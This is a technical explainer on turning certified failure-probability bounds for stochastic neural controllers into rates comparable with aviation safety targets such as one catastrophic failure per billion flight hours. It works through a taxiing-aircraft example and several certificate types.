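# Interpreting certified failure probabilities against engineering safety targets

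## Background: certified bounds and safety targets

A neural controller is a trained neural network that chooses a system's control inputs, such as a steering angle or a throttle setting, from the system's measured state. Inspecting the network's weights reveals little about how it will behave in untested situations, so researchers in formal verification have built tools that prove properties of the controller and the system it controls, taken together. When the system's behavior is partly random, these tools produce a certified bound, which is an upper limit on the probability of failure in a mathematical model of the system, or equivalently a lower limit on the probability of safety. The object that proves the bound is called a certificate, and it is usually a function of the state whose properties a computer can check.

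Engineers who approve aircraft also use failure probabilities, but in different units from certified bounds. Their best-known target allows about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To decide whether a controller with a certified bound is good enough to fly, an assessor has to convert the bound into the target's units. The conversion takes several steps, and a careless step can change the result by orders of magnitude.

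### The closed loop

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied an aircraft taxiing along a runway, using a flight simulator and a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan moving at 5 metres per second. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway, and the image is reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. From this image, a neural network estimates the crosstrack position p, the distance in metres from the centreline, and the heading error θ, the angle between the nose and the direction of the runway. A fixed formula converts these estimates into a steering angle, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, with both angles in degrees. The network and the formula together make up the controller.

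The true values of p and θ are the state of the system. The plant, as control engineers call the machine under control, is here the aircraft on its wheels, and in the model it moves by two rules:

p′ = p + v Δt sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

Here v is the taxi speed, L is the 5 metres between the front and back wheels, and Δt is the length of one time step. If the aircraft is 2 metres to one side of the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the formula gives about 1.5 degrees of steering back towards it, which turns the nose by about 1.5 degrees per second. At the next step the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats. This is a closed loop, because each output of the controller changes its next input. A misreading at one step changes where the aircraft goes, so the next picture is taken from a different place, and errors can compound.

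Those two rules are deterministic, and the randomness comes from the images. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied an experimental Boeing system for the same kind of task. They point out that one position of the aircraft can produce many different images, depending on light, weather and the state of the camera. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of error frequencies measured on 11,108 images. For instance, when the true heading belonged to the class labelled zero, the network reported that class 67.5 per cent of the time and one of the other two classes the rest of the time. With the table in place, the present state determines only the probability of each possible next state.

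The usual general form of such a system, as in Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, is

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ), with uₜ = π(xₜ)

where xₜ is the state at step t, uₜ is the control input, π is the controller, f is the rule by which the plant moves, and wₜ is a random disturbance. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, add a common assumption: the disturbance at each step is a fresh draw, independent of the earlier ones, from one fixed distribution. This makes the mathematics tractable, but it is also a claim about the physical world, and sometimes a doubtful one. A low sun on a wet runway does not come and go from one step to the next. It lasts for the whole run.

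### Sets, horizon and reach-avoid probability

An analyst defines success and failure by choosing three sets of states. The initial set contains the states from which a run may start. The unsafe set contains the states that count as failure. Katz and colleagues put the runway edges 10 metres either side of the centreline, so every state with |p| greater than 10 metres is unsafe. The goal set contains the states the system should reach, here a small region around the centreline with the aircraft's nose pointing along it. The horizon H is the number of steps considered, which may be unlimited.

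The reach-avoid probability combines these. It is the probability that the system reaches the goal set within the horizon without first entering the unsafe set, from the worst starting state allowed. In symbols, following Mazouz and colleagues with G for the goal set, U for the unsafe set and X₀ for the initial set:

P = inf over x₀ in X₀ of Pr[ xₖ ∈ G for some k ≤ H, and xⱼ ∉ U for every j < k ]

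The "inf" (infimum, in effect the smallest value) makes this a worst case. Suppose a run that starts on the centreline succeeds with probability 0.9999 and one that starts 8 metres out succeeds with probability 0.97. If both starts are in the initial set, the reach-avoid probability is at most 0.97, however rarely an aircraft starts 8 metres out. The definition also covers a run only until it reaches the goal, so an aircraft that reaches the centreline at step 30 and runs off the edge at step 60 counts as a success.

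Papers across the field use the same terms with small variations. Žikelić and colleagues use an infinite time horizon and seek a controller that meets a chosen probability threshold. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) keeps the initial, unsafe and goal sets but applies the idea to continuous-time systems disturbed by random noise at every instant.

The analyst chooses the sets, and this choice affects the probability of failure. Păsăreanu and colleagues count an aircraft as having left the taxiway when it is 8 metres from the centreline, rather than 10, and they count a heading more than 35 degrees off as a separate failure. An industrial partner supplied both limits. Enlarging the unsafe set can raise the probability of failure but cannot lower it, so two certificates for "staying on the pavement" may differ because they use different limits.

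Some guarantees do not involve probability. Katz and colleagues proved that their aircraft stays on the runway from any crosstrack position within the edges if its initial heading error is reasonably small. For initial headings within 10 degrees, they also proved that it settles near the centreline within 16 seconds. These proofs cover every image that a second network, trained to imitate the camera, can produce from the allowed inputs, but no other images. The guarantees can hold without probabilities because the inputs are bounded. A disturbance such as Gaussian noise has no largest value, so some sequence of gusts can usually push the aircraft off any runway, and the best anyone can prove is that such sequences are improbable.

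### An example bound

Suppose a verification tool certifies that the taxiing aircraft is safe with probability at least 0.99 over 100 steps. This means that, in the model, the probability of entering the unsafe set during those steps is at most 0.01 from any state in the initial set. The result covers only the "avoid" half of reach-avoid, so an aircraft that stayed parked on the centreline would satisfy it. The 0.01 is an upper bound, and the true probability in the model could be 0.009 or one in a million.

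The bound of 0.01 is a probability per 100 steps, while the target of one in a billion is a probability per flight hour. Dividing one by the other to conclude that the controller misses the target by a factor of ten million is therefore meaningless. A valid comparison depends on how long a step lasts. If a step lasts one second, the bound covers 500 metres of runway, but if it lasts a twentieth of a second, the bound covers only 25 metres, which is hardly a taxi run. It also depends on how many such runs a flight includes, which the bound doesn't specify.

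The certificate and the aviation targets also concern different events. The certificate bounds the probability of crossing a line 10 metres from the centre, whereas aviation targets are defined in terms of harm. Crossing that line at 18 kilometres per hour could mean a wheel in soft grass or a collision with a fuel truck. We cannot tell which target applies until someone has worked out which of these outcomes the unsafe set represents.

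A certified bound takes its model as true, so the 0.01 limits the randomness inside the model and leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, such as gusts that nobody can predict however much they study the wind. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more information could in principle reduce. For example, the tyres may grip less than the model assumes, or the model may leave out something that matters, like a slope in the runway. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, 2026) describes how differently the two behave over time. Noise enters afresh at every instant, while a wrong parameter acts the same way throughout, causing a systematic bias that compounds along the run. Over long horizons, wrong parameters and wrong model structure tend to dominate. The difference is greater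 across a fleet, where gusts spoil a few scattered runs but a wrong value for tyre grip affects every run of every aircraft. Whether an uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends partly on how the analyst sets up the model. An unknown starting position is epistemic if it is fixed but poorly measured, and aleatoric if it varies naturally from run to run. Both kinds can also affect the same number. The 67.5 per cent in the taxiing study describes randomness in the network's readings, but it comes from a finite set of images and may itself be inaccurate.

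### The aviation targets

In the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety rules for aircraft design. For transport aircraft, the class that includes airliners, the rule on systems and equipment is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness standards, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised in August of that year. The numbers are in the guidance that came out three days later, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which engineers usually cite by its number, AC 25.1309-1B. It is an advisory circular, meaning that it describes one acceptable way to show compliance and does not have the force of law. (The Caravan is a smaller aircraft and falls under a different part of the rules. The taxi task serves here as a stand-in for the same function on a larger one.)

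The basic unit of the guidance is the failure condition, a condition that affects the aircraft, its occupants or other people and results at least partly from one or more failures or errors. Errors include mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, so the definition can therefore cover a neural controller that steers off a runway when no part has broken. The guidance also covers the ground phases of a flight, including taxiing.

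Each failure condition gets a severity class according to its effects, and each class has an allowed probability. This probability is an average per flight hour, normally calculated by dividing the probability of the condition on a flight of mean duration by that duration.

| Severity class | Typical effects | Probability term | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Upper end with tolerance |
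|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | Order of 10⁻³ or less, but above the order of 10⁻⁵ | None given |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less, but above the order of 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less, but above the order of 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
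| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

A fifth label, "no safety effect", has no probability requirement. The range for minor conditions is only for reference, and an applicant need not calculate a probability for them. A ​condition's probability may fall below its range, so a major failure condition with a calculated probability of 10⁻⁸ complies comfortably.

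The last column comes from the phrase "on the order of". The FAA accepts a factor of two as within the order of magnitude for a remote condition and a factor of three for the two rarer terms, and it may accept more case by case for very low probabilities. It allows this because data on component failure rates are seldom precise enough to support an accurate figure, so calculated probabilities of 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ may not really differ. The allowance is too small to cover a controller whose certified failure probability, once in the right units, is a hundred times too high.

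The numbers correspond to verbal definitions, which are perhaps easier to grasp. A remote condition is not expected to occur in the life of any individual aircraft, but may occur several times across a number of aircraft of the type. An extremely remote condition may occur a few times in the total life of all aircraft of the type. An extremely improbable condition should not occur in that time. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses classes and limits that are the same in substance. It appears alongside neighbouring rules in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*.

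### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a very short calculation with round inputs. The historical appendix of the FAA circular traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the probability of a severe accident at the time to be about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. They estimated that roughly 10 per cent of those accidents came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. A new aircraft should do no worse, so the probability of a severe accident caused by its systems should be below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

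At that stage there was no separate number for a single catastrophic failure condition. The Concorde standard capped the sum of all of them at 10⁻⁷ and otherwise relied on the fail-safe principle that no single failure, however unlikely, should foreseeably lead to catastrophe. The trouble was that checking a sum means analysing every hazard on the aircraft first, which the regulators found onerous and somewhat impractical. The later British Civil Airworthiness Requirements got round this by assuming that an aircraft has no more than one hundred catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and giving each an equal share:

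10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in its first circular on the subject, in 1982, and the values have not changed since. EASA follows the same steps and calls the figure of a hundred conditions, used in the last step, an arbitrary assumption.

Accounts differ on the starting figure. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*, starts with roughly four accidents per million hours from all causes in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per ten million hours, and Vincent says regulators then chose one per ten million to improve on the record. The FAA's version fits the dates better because it places the Concorde standard in the 1960s. The accounts agree from 10⁻⁷ onwards.

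The 10⁻⁹ target should not be read as a measured boundary between safe and unsafe, because it depends on how many catastrophic conditions the regulators assumed. Ten would have given a target of 10⁻⁸, and a thousand would have given 10⁻¹⁰. The FAA has kept its values because aircraft have been acceptably safe in service under these numbers, together with fail-safe design and engineering judgement. For an assessor the target is therefore fixed, whatever one thinks of its derivation. The circular also states that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough where experience indicates that the condition can occur.

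### A target for each failure condition

Because of the division by one hundred, the one-in-a-billion allowance applies to a single catastrophic failure condition, not to the loss of the aircraft or to a component such as a controller.

Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a message to a system safety mailing list, quotes a worked example from a 1982 book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye that the UK Civil Aviation Authority published. If an aircraft type has 100 catastrophic conditions, each at its limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the total is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 300,000 hours annually, so one of the 100 conditions would occur once every 30-odd years. Lloyd and Tye considered this close to "virtually never". Any particular condition would occur about once every 3,300 years.

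Fleets have since grown, and Ladkin gives 1,115 as the number of Boeing 787s in service. At the same 3,000 hours a year per aircraft, that fleet flies about 3.3 million hours annually, and a total failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would mean a catastrophic system failure about every three years. Real aircraft types do not have a hundred conditions all exactly at the limit, so this is not a forecast. But it shows that a target that looks extremely strict for one aircraft is much less strict for a large fleet, and that using the whole allowance on many conditions would be harmful.

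If a neural controller's errors can lead to two separate catastrophic conditions, such as a high-speed runway departure and a collision with another aircraft, each condition has its own limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A certificate whose unsafe set covers only the runway edge does not cover the collision. Each limit applies to the combined probability of the condition from all causes, not just controller errors. A brake fault or a burst tyre can also cause a runway departure. If those already account for 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, the controller can contribute at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, before any tolerance is applied.

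## Reading what a certificate guarantees

The exact probability that a closed-loop system fails within k steps from a given state is the average, over the next disturbance, of the probability that it fails within k − 1 steps from the state that follows. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) build their analysis on this rule in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*. They explain that nobody can apply it directly to a continuous state space because there are infinitely many states, and each would need its own calculation.

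A certificate avoids the problem by using a simpler function that bounds the exact answer conservatively. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the broadest definition, under which any bounded function that never exceeds the true reach-avoid probability is a certificate. In practice, types of certificate differ in the conditions a computer must check, and those conditions determine which event's probability the final number bounds.

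### The supermartingale certificate

Žikelić and colleagues introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale, a continuous function V that gives every state a value of zero or more. It helps to think of V as a danger level. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, list three conditions for certifying a reach-avoid probability of at least ρ:

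1. V(x) ≤ 1 at every state in the initial set.
2. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
3. At every state outside the goal set where V(x) is below 1/(1 − ρ), the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

For ρ = 0.99, the threshold in the second condition is 100. A run starts at a danger level of 1 or less and has to reach 100 before it can enter the unsafe set, but the level falls on average at every step.

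Suppose we stop each run when it first reaches the goal or V reaches 100, and let p be the probability that V reaches 100 first. The runs where V reaches 100 first stop with a value of at least 100 and the others with a value of at least 0, so the average value at stopping is at least 100p. The average started at 1 or less and never rose, so 100p ≤ 1 and p is at most 0.01. For a general ρ, the same steps give p/(1 − ρ) ≤ 1, so the probability of failure is at most 1 − ρ.

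A gambler who starts with £1, cannot borrow and never gets favourable odds has at most a one in a hundred chance of ever holding £100. The gambler's money is a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. More generally, by Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at V(x₀) has a probability of at most V(x₀)/λ of ever reaching a level λ.

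The argument so far does not rule out a third outcome, in which the run continues forever without reaching either the goal or the threshold. A positive ε rules this out, because V loses at least ε per step on average and cannot fall below zero, so the mean number of steps before a run stops is at most 1/ε. A run therefore stops with probability 1, and it reaches the goal with probability at least ρ. Žikelić and colleagues note that ε can be zero if the certificate only has to prove avoidance. An assessor should still ask for its value, since the certificate sets no deadline. With ε = 0.001, the only conclusion about timing is that the mean run takes at most 1,000 steps.

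The third condition has to hold at infinitely many states, but a computer can check only finitely many. The usual verifier lays a grid over the state space and checks that the decrease at each grid point is larger than the condition requires. This extra margin covers the states in between, and it has to grow with the steepness of V, which makes high probabilities hard to certify. For ρ = 0.999999, V must climb from 1 to a million between the initial set and the unsafe set, which is why Badings and colleagues work with its logarithm.

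### The finite-horizon barrier certificate

A barrier certificate proves avoidance only, and it allows the danger level to rise. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, trace the idea to Kushner's earlier work on stochastic stability. The certificate is a function B that is at least 0 everywhere, at least 1 on the unsafe set and at most η on the initial set. From any safe state, its expected value after one step is at most B(x) + β. Then

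Pr[the system enters the unsafe set within H steps] ≤ η + βH

The proof uses the rule from the start of this section. Write Fₖ(x) for the exact probability of entering the unsafe set within k steps from x. The claim is that Fₖ(x) ≤ B(x) + kβ. With no steps left, F₀ is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere, and B is at least as large in both places. Now suppose the claim holds for k steps. From a safe state x with next state x′,

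Fₖ₊₁(x) = E[Fₖ(x′)] ≤ E[B(x′)] + kβ ≤ B(x) + (k + 1)β

so it also holds for k + 1 steps, and therefore for H. Since B is at most η on the initial set, the bound follows.

The bound includes η once, for the starting position, and β once for every step, so each extra step raises it by β. Part of that growth reflects a real increase in the risk of failure. Laurenti and Lahijanian point out that if each step adds Gaussian noise to the state, the system has zero probability of staying in a bounded safe set forever. Setting β to 0 would give a bound for an unlimited horizon, but no useful certificate of that kind can exist for such a system.

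The formula can also exceed 1, which makes it useless as a bound on a probability. Santoyo and colleagues improve on it for systems that pull B back towards zero. If the expected next value is at most B(x)/a + β, with a sufficiently above 1, the bound becomes 1 − (1 − η)(1 − β)ᴴ. This is the failure probability of a system that survives its start with probability 1 − η and then fails with probability β at each step. For β = 0.001, negligible η and 2,000 steps, the simple formula gives 2 and the improved one gives about 0.86.

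### Certificates that change with time

The main weakness of the barrier bound is that it adds β, the largest expected growth at any safe state, at every step. The largest growth often occurs near the edge of the safe set, where a well-controlled system rarely goes.

One remedy is to use a separate function for each number of steps remaining. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) does this for avoidance and obtains a failure bound of η + β₁ + β₂ + … + β_H, where each step has its own growth allowance. A single barrier function is the special case in which all the functions are equal and so are the allowances. The best sequence therefore cannot give a worse bound than the best single function of the same complexity, and it often gives a much better one. One of the paper's test systems moves along a line, drifts outwards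 by 5 per cent per step and receives Gaussian noise. Over five steps, a single polynomial of degree 30 gave a starting term of 0.076 and a growth term of 0.024, for a failure bound of 0.10. A sequence of degree-4 polynomials gave 0.016 and 0.00006, for a bound of about 0.016.

The time-varying reach-avoid certificate of Mazouz and colleagues, also from 2026, works from the other side. Its function R(x, i) stands for the probability of success from state x with i steps left, so high values are good. Besides being non-negative, it satisfies the following conditions, where every α and β is a slack term of zero or more:

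- R(x, i) is at most 1 + αᵢ on the goal set and at most αᵢ on the unsafe set.
- With no steps left, R(x, 0) is at most α₀ at every safe state outside the goal.
- At safe states outside the goal, R(x, i) ≤ E[R(x′, i − 1)] − αᵢ₋₁ + αᵢ + βᵢ.
- R(x, H) is at least γ on the initial set.

The reach-avoid probability is then at least

γ − (α_H + β₁ + β₂ + … + β_H)

Another induction on the number of steps left proves that the true probability of success with k steps left is at least R(x, k) − αₖ − (β₁ + … + βₖ). Each further step adds one β, while the α terms cancel from one step to the next, so only αₖ remains. If γ is 0.998, α_H is 0.001 and the β terms add up to 0.002, the certified probability of success is 0.995.

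The α terms are needed because R is a polynomial. Without them, R would have to be exactly zero throughout the unsafe set, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. The extra freedom increases computing time. Mazouz and colleagues put the worst case at (H + 1)³ times the computing time for a single function of the same degree, although lower degrees often suffice.

An assessor should be careful with the same paper's single-function version, which gives the bound γ − α − Hβ, because its listed conditions omit the requirement for the moment when no steps remain. Suppose an aircraft is parked 5 metres from the centreline, and R is 1 at that spot and on the goal set but falls to 0 at the runway edge. The aircraft never moves, so R never changes. Every listed condition holds with γ = 1 and no slack, so the formula certifies success with probability 1 even though the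 aircraft will never reach the centreline. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding condition for an unlimited horizon, which assumes that the system has zero probability of remaining for ever in safe states outside the goal. In the supermartingale certificate, ε ensures this. For a deadline of H steps, the time-varying form already includes the missing requirement.

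### Questions to ask of any certificate

| | Reach-avoid supermartingale | Finite-horizon barrier | Time-varying reach-avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on failure | 1 − ρ | η + βH | 1 − γ + α_H + β₁ + … + β_H |
| Horizon | Unlimited | H steps | H steps |
| Does missing the goal count as failure? | Only if the system never reaches it | There is no goal | Yes, if the system takes more than H steps |
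| Cover after the goal | None | Not applicable: covers every step up to H | None |

All three formulas bound the failure probability from the worst state in the initial set, but the functions behind them also give a limit for each starting state. By Ville's inequality, a run from a known start x₀ fails with probability at most V(x₀)(1 − ρ), so a start with V = 0.2 has a limit one fifth of the certified one. Santoyo and colleagues do the same for barriers by replacing η with B(x₀). An assessor who knows where runs start in service can average these limits over those starts to get a limit for a randomly chosen run, which is closer to what an aviation average measures. Simulated success rates are often averages too, and a good average can hide a rare start from which the controller nearly always fails.

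Whether failure includes reaching the goal late depends on the certificate. Under a time-varying reach-avoid certificate with a horizon of 100 steps, an aircraft that reaches the centreline at step 101 has failed, even if it never entered the unsafe set. The certified limit is still a valid upper bound on the probability of entering the unsafe set within those 100 steps, but it may be far too high because it also covers late runs. A supermartingale certificate has no deadline, so a run that takes an hour to finish a one-minute task counts as a success, which is a problem for some purposes.

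A plain reach-avoid certificate guarantees nothing about what the system does after it reaches the goal. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) adds a second pair of danger levels inside the goal set. Once a run falls to the lower level α_S, it must rise to the upper level β_S before it can leave, so by the same argument as before it stays forever with probability at least 1 − α_S/β_S. If a controller reaches the goal safely with probability at least 0.99 and stays there with probability at least 0.999, the two failure limits add up to 0.011.

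Staying forever is a strong requirement, though. In the model that Neustroev and colleagues use, the noise vanishes at the point where the system settles, but wind still disturbs an aircraft after it reaches the centreline. In that case it makes more sense to follow the reach-avoid certificate with a finite-horizon barrier certificate whose initial set contains the whole goal set, and to add the two bounds on failure probability.

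A certified bound depends on assumptions about the disturbances. Each derivation takes an expected value over the next disturbance, so each needs a stated probability distribution and independence from step to step. Badings and colleagues also require bounded disturbances, while Mazouz and colleagues allow Gaussian ones. Cao and colleagues point out that the supermartingale certificate also assumes the system can never leave the region V covers, whatever the disturbance. Additive Gaussian noise violates this assumption for any bounded region. An analyst can repair the certificate by treating everything beyond the region as unsafe, but then has to check the expected decrease again with the new unsafe states included.

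A certificate also assumes a particular time step. Neustroev and colleagues warn that a certificate for a discrete-time model gives no formal guarantee for a system that moves in continuous time. With one-second steps, an aircraft could in principle put a wheel over the edge and bring it back between two steps, and the run would still count as safe.

### Starts outside the initial set

The certified figure applies only to runs that start in the initial set, and in service some runs won't. Let q be the probability that a run starts outside it. Then

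Pr[failure] = (1 − q) × Pr[failure, given a start inside] + q × Pr[failure, given a start outside]

The first conditional probability is at most 1 − ρ, and the second is at most 1, since the certified figure does not constrain it. So the overall probability of failure is at most (1 − ρ) + q. For a barrier certificate, the bound is η + βH + q.

The added term can easily make up most of the limit. With ρ = 0.9999 and one run in a thousand starting outside the initial set, the limit is 0.0011, and the certified failure probability is less than a tenth of that. Proving a higher ρ would barely lower the limit. Enlarging the initial set lowers q, but the certificate then has to cover harder starting states, so the certified failure probability usually rises.

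Sometimes the existing certificate also gives a useful bound for some starts outside the initial set. V often rises gradually beyond that set, and a start with V = 3 fails with probability at most 3(1 − ρ), which is far better than assuming certain failure. This bound applies only where the computer has checked the certificate's conditions. The assessor also needs to know what counts as a start. For a taxiing aircraft, the run starts when the neural controller takes over, even if the pilot hands over halfway through a turn.

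### A worked case

Suppose an analyst has a barrier certificate for the taxiing aircraft, with steps of one second. The initial set contains positions within 2 metres of the centreline and headings within 5 degrees of the runway's direction. The unsafe set is everything more than 10 metres out. The computer has verified η = 0.002 and β = 0.00003. Over 100 steps, the limit on the probability of leaving the runway is

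0.002 + 0.00003 × 100 = 0.005

from the worst start in the initial set. The operator's records suggest that one run in a thousand starts outside that set, which brings the limit to 0.006 for a run in service.

The analyst then learns that the usual taxi route takes 200 seconds. The conditions on B do not depend on the horizon, so the same function still works, and the limit becomes 0.002 + 0.006 + 0.001 = 0.009. Doubling the horizon raises the limit by only half because η and q do not grow with the horizon. If the records also show that B averages 0.0005 over the starts inside the set, the analyst may use that average in place of η and report 0.0075. This limit holds for a run chosen at random from service like that in the records, but not for every start.

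### Upper limits and estimates

None of these figures is a prediction that six or nine runs in a thousand will leave the runway. A certified bound depends on the controller and the plant, but also on how good a function the analyst's software managed to find. Laurenti and Lahijanian show how much the search can matter. Their system is a point on a line that receives a random push at each of ten steps, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It starts within 0.25 of the centre and is safe within 1. Its true probability of staying safe is 0.9884. They certified it in several ways:

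| Method | Certified probability of safety | Implied limit on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier: 1 on the unsafe set, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 1 |
| Barrier: polynomial of degree 2 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Barrier: polynomial of degree 4 | 0.8275 | 0.1725 |
| Barrier: polynomial of degree 16 | 0.8386 | 0.1614 |
| Barrier: neural network | 0.802 | 0.198 |
| Grid with cells 0.1 wide | 0.751 | 0.249 |
| Grid with cells 0.02 wide | 0.975 | 0.025 |

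Every row gives a correct bound on the failure probability of the same system, whose true value is 0.0116. In the first row, the next push from the edge of the safe set takes the point out about half the time, so β is 0.5 and the bound over ten steps is 5, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Raising the polynomial's degree from 12 to 16 did not improve the bound, and the best barrier bound is still about 14 times the true value. The grid methods divide the safe set into cells and take the worst case within each. Their bounds approach the true value as the cells shrink, which barrier bounds in general do not, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

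A weak bound is therefore poor evidence against a controller. If a requirement allows one failure per thousand runs and the certified upper bound is 0.006, the certificate does not establish whether the controller complies. Failure to find a certificate is also poor evidence against the controller. The algorithm of Žikelić and colleagues returns "Unknown" when it runs out of time, which may result from a coarse grid or an unsuitable network as easily as from a dangerous controller.

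Showing that a controller is unsafe requires a lower bound on its failure probability. Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025) note in *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* that standard barrier methods do not provide one, and they derive separate conditions that do, with the inequalities reversed. Together, the upper and lower bounds give an interval for the failure probability. If the interval is 0.0001 to 0.006, it does not show whether the controller meets a requirement of one in a thousand, but a better certificate might. If the interval is 0.002 to 0.006, the controller does not meet the requirement in that model, and no better certificate can change that result.

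## Converting a bound per episode into a rate per flight hour

A certified bound covers one window of H steps, lasting T hours. To convert the bound into a rate, the assessor needs to know how many windows occur per flight hour, which depends on how the aircraft uses the controller. A controller that steers for the whole flight runs windows back to back, while one that only lands the aircraft runs one window per flight. The same bound can give rates that differ by more than a factor of a hundred between these two cases.

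### Windows back to back

Suppose the probability of failure in any one window is at most p, whatever happened in the windows before it. The system then survives the first window with probability at least 1 − p and the first two with probability at least (1 − p)². In general,

Pr[no failure in N consecutive windows] ≥ (1 − p)ᴺ

Reliability engineers usually work with a constant failure rate λ, under which an item survives for a time T with probability e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 1 − p gives the equivalent rate:

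λ = −ln(1 − p)/T

For rare events this is almost exactly p/T, which is too low by a fraction of about p/2. That error is 0.5% when p is 0.01 and negligible at any probability acceptable in aviation. If the controller restarts from an allowed state after each failure, p/T is also an upper bound on the expected number of failures per hour. The FAA defines its averages in a similar way, as the predicted number of occurrences over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total operating hours.

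At ten steps a second, the earlier certificate of 0.99 over 100 steps covers a 10-second window, and an hour holds 360 such windows. The bound allows up to 3.6 expected failures an hour, and the guaranteed probability of surviving the hour is 0.99³⁶⁰, or about 2.7 per cent. One failure per billion hours would require a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹/360, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹², per window, so the certified bound of 0.01 is 3.6 billion times too high.

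The length of a step changes all of these numbers:

| Length of a step | Windows per hour | Limit on expected failures per hour | Guaranteed survival of one hour | p needed for 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 36 | 0.36 | 70% | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.1 seconds | 360 | 3.6 | 2.7% | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.05 seconds | 720 | 7.2 | 0.07% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |

### When one window can follow another

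The survival formula is valid only if the bound holds in every window, so each window has to begin in the initial set. A certificate for avoidance alone does not ensure this. In the taxi example, runs start within 2 metres of the centreline and the unsafe set begins at 10 metres. An aircraft that is 7 metres from the centreline at the last step has completed its window safely, but the bound does not cover its next window, which starts outside the initial set.

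The remedy is to count a window as failed if the system either enters the unsafe set or ends outside the initial set. If p bounds the probability of that combined event from every allowed start, the survival formula holds. An analyst who uses a separate barrier function for each number of steps remaining can account for the combined event by requiring the function for zero steps remaining to be at least 1 on the unsafe set and everywhere outside the initial set. The usual proof by induction then applies without changes.

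This makes p larger, perhaps much larger. Suppose an aircraft leaves the runway with probability at most 0.001 per window, and ends the window more than 2 metres off-centre with probability at most 0.01. The bound to chain across windows is then the sum, 0.011. Most of the events counted as failures would be harmless, but the guarantee no longer applies after any of them. Widening the initial set to the whole safe set would avoid the need to return to a smaller set, but the certificate would then have to cover an aircraft that starts right beside the runway edge, and the bound from that start is usually poor.

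Reach-avoid certificates chain more naturally, provided the goal set lies inside the initial set, because a successful run ends where the next one may begin. However, a run ends when it reaches the goal set, which may happen well before step H. If the next run starts immediately, an hour can hold many more runs than if each lasted H steps, so the assessor should divide p by the duration of the shortest possible run, not the longest.

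When windows are chained, the analyst also can't average the bound over the usual starting states, because each later window starts in the state where the previous one ended, and those states may have a quite different distribution. Unless the analyst knows that distribution, they must use the worst-case bound as p in (1 − p)ᴺ.

Causes that persist from window to window affect the rate less than they affect the survival formula. Suppose a low sun makes the controller fail in every window on one day in a hundred, and it never fails on other days. The average failure probability per window is 0.01, and the expected number of failures is still 3.6 an hour, because expected counts add up whether or not the events are independent. However, 99 per cent of hours pass without a failure, whereas the survival formula, which assumes independence, gives 2.7 per cent.

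### Barrier bounds over a whole hour

With a single barrier function, there is usually no need to chain, because the analyst can set H to cover the whole period of operation. At ten steps a second, an hour has 36,000 steps, and the requirement is

η + 36,000β ≤ 10⁻⁹

Even if η were zero, β would have to be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is far smaller than the tolerances of common numerical solvers. The certificate in the taxi example had one-second steps and a β of 0.00003. Over an hour, or 3,600 steps, β alone would raise the bound to 0.108, about a hundred million times the target.

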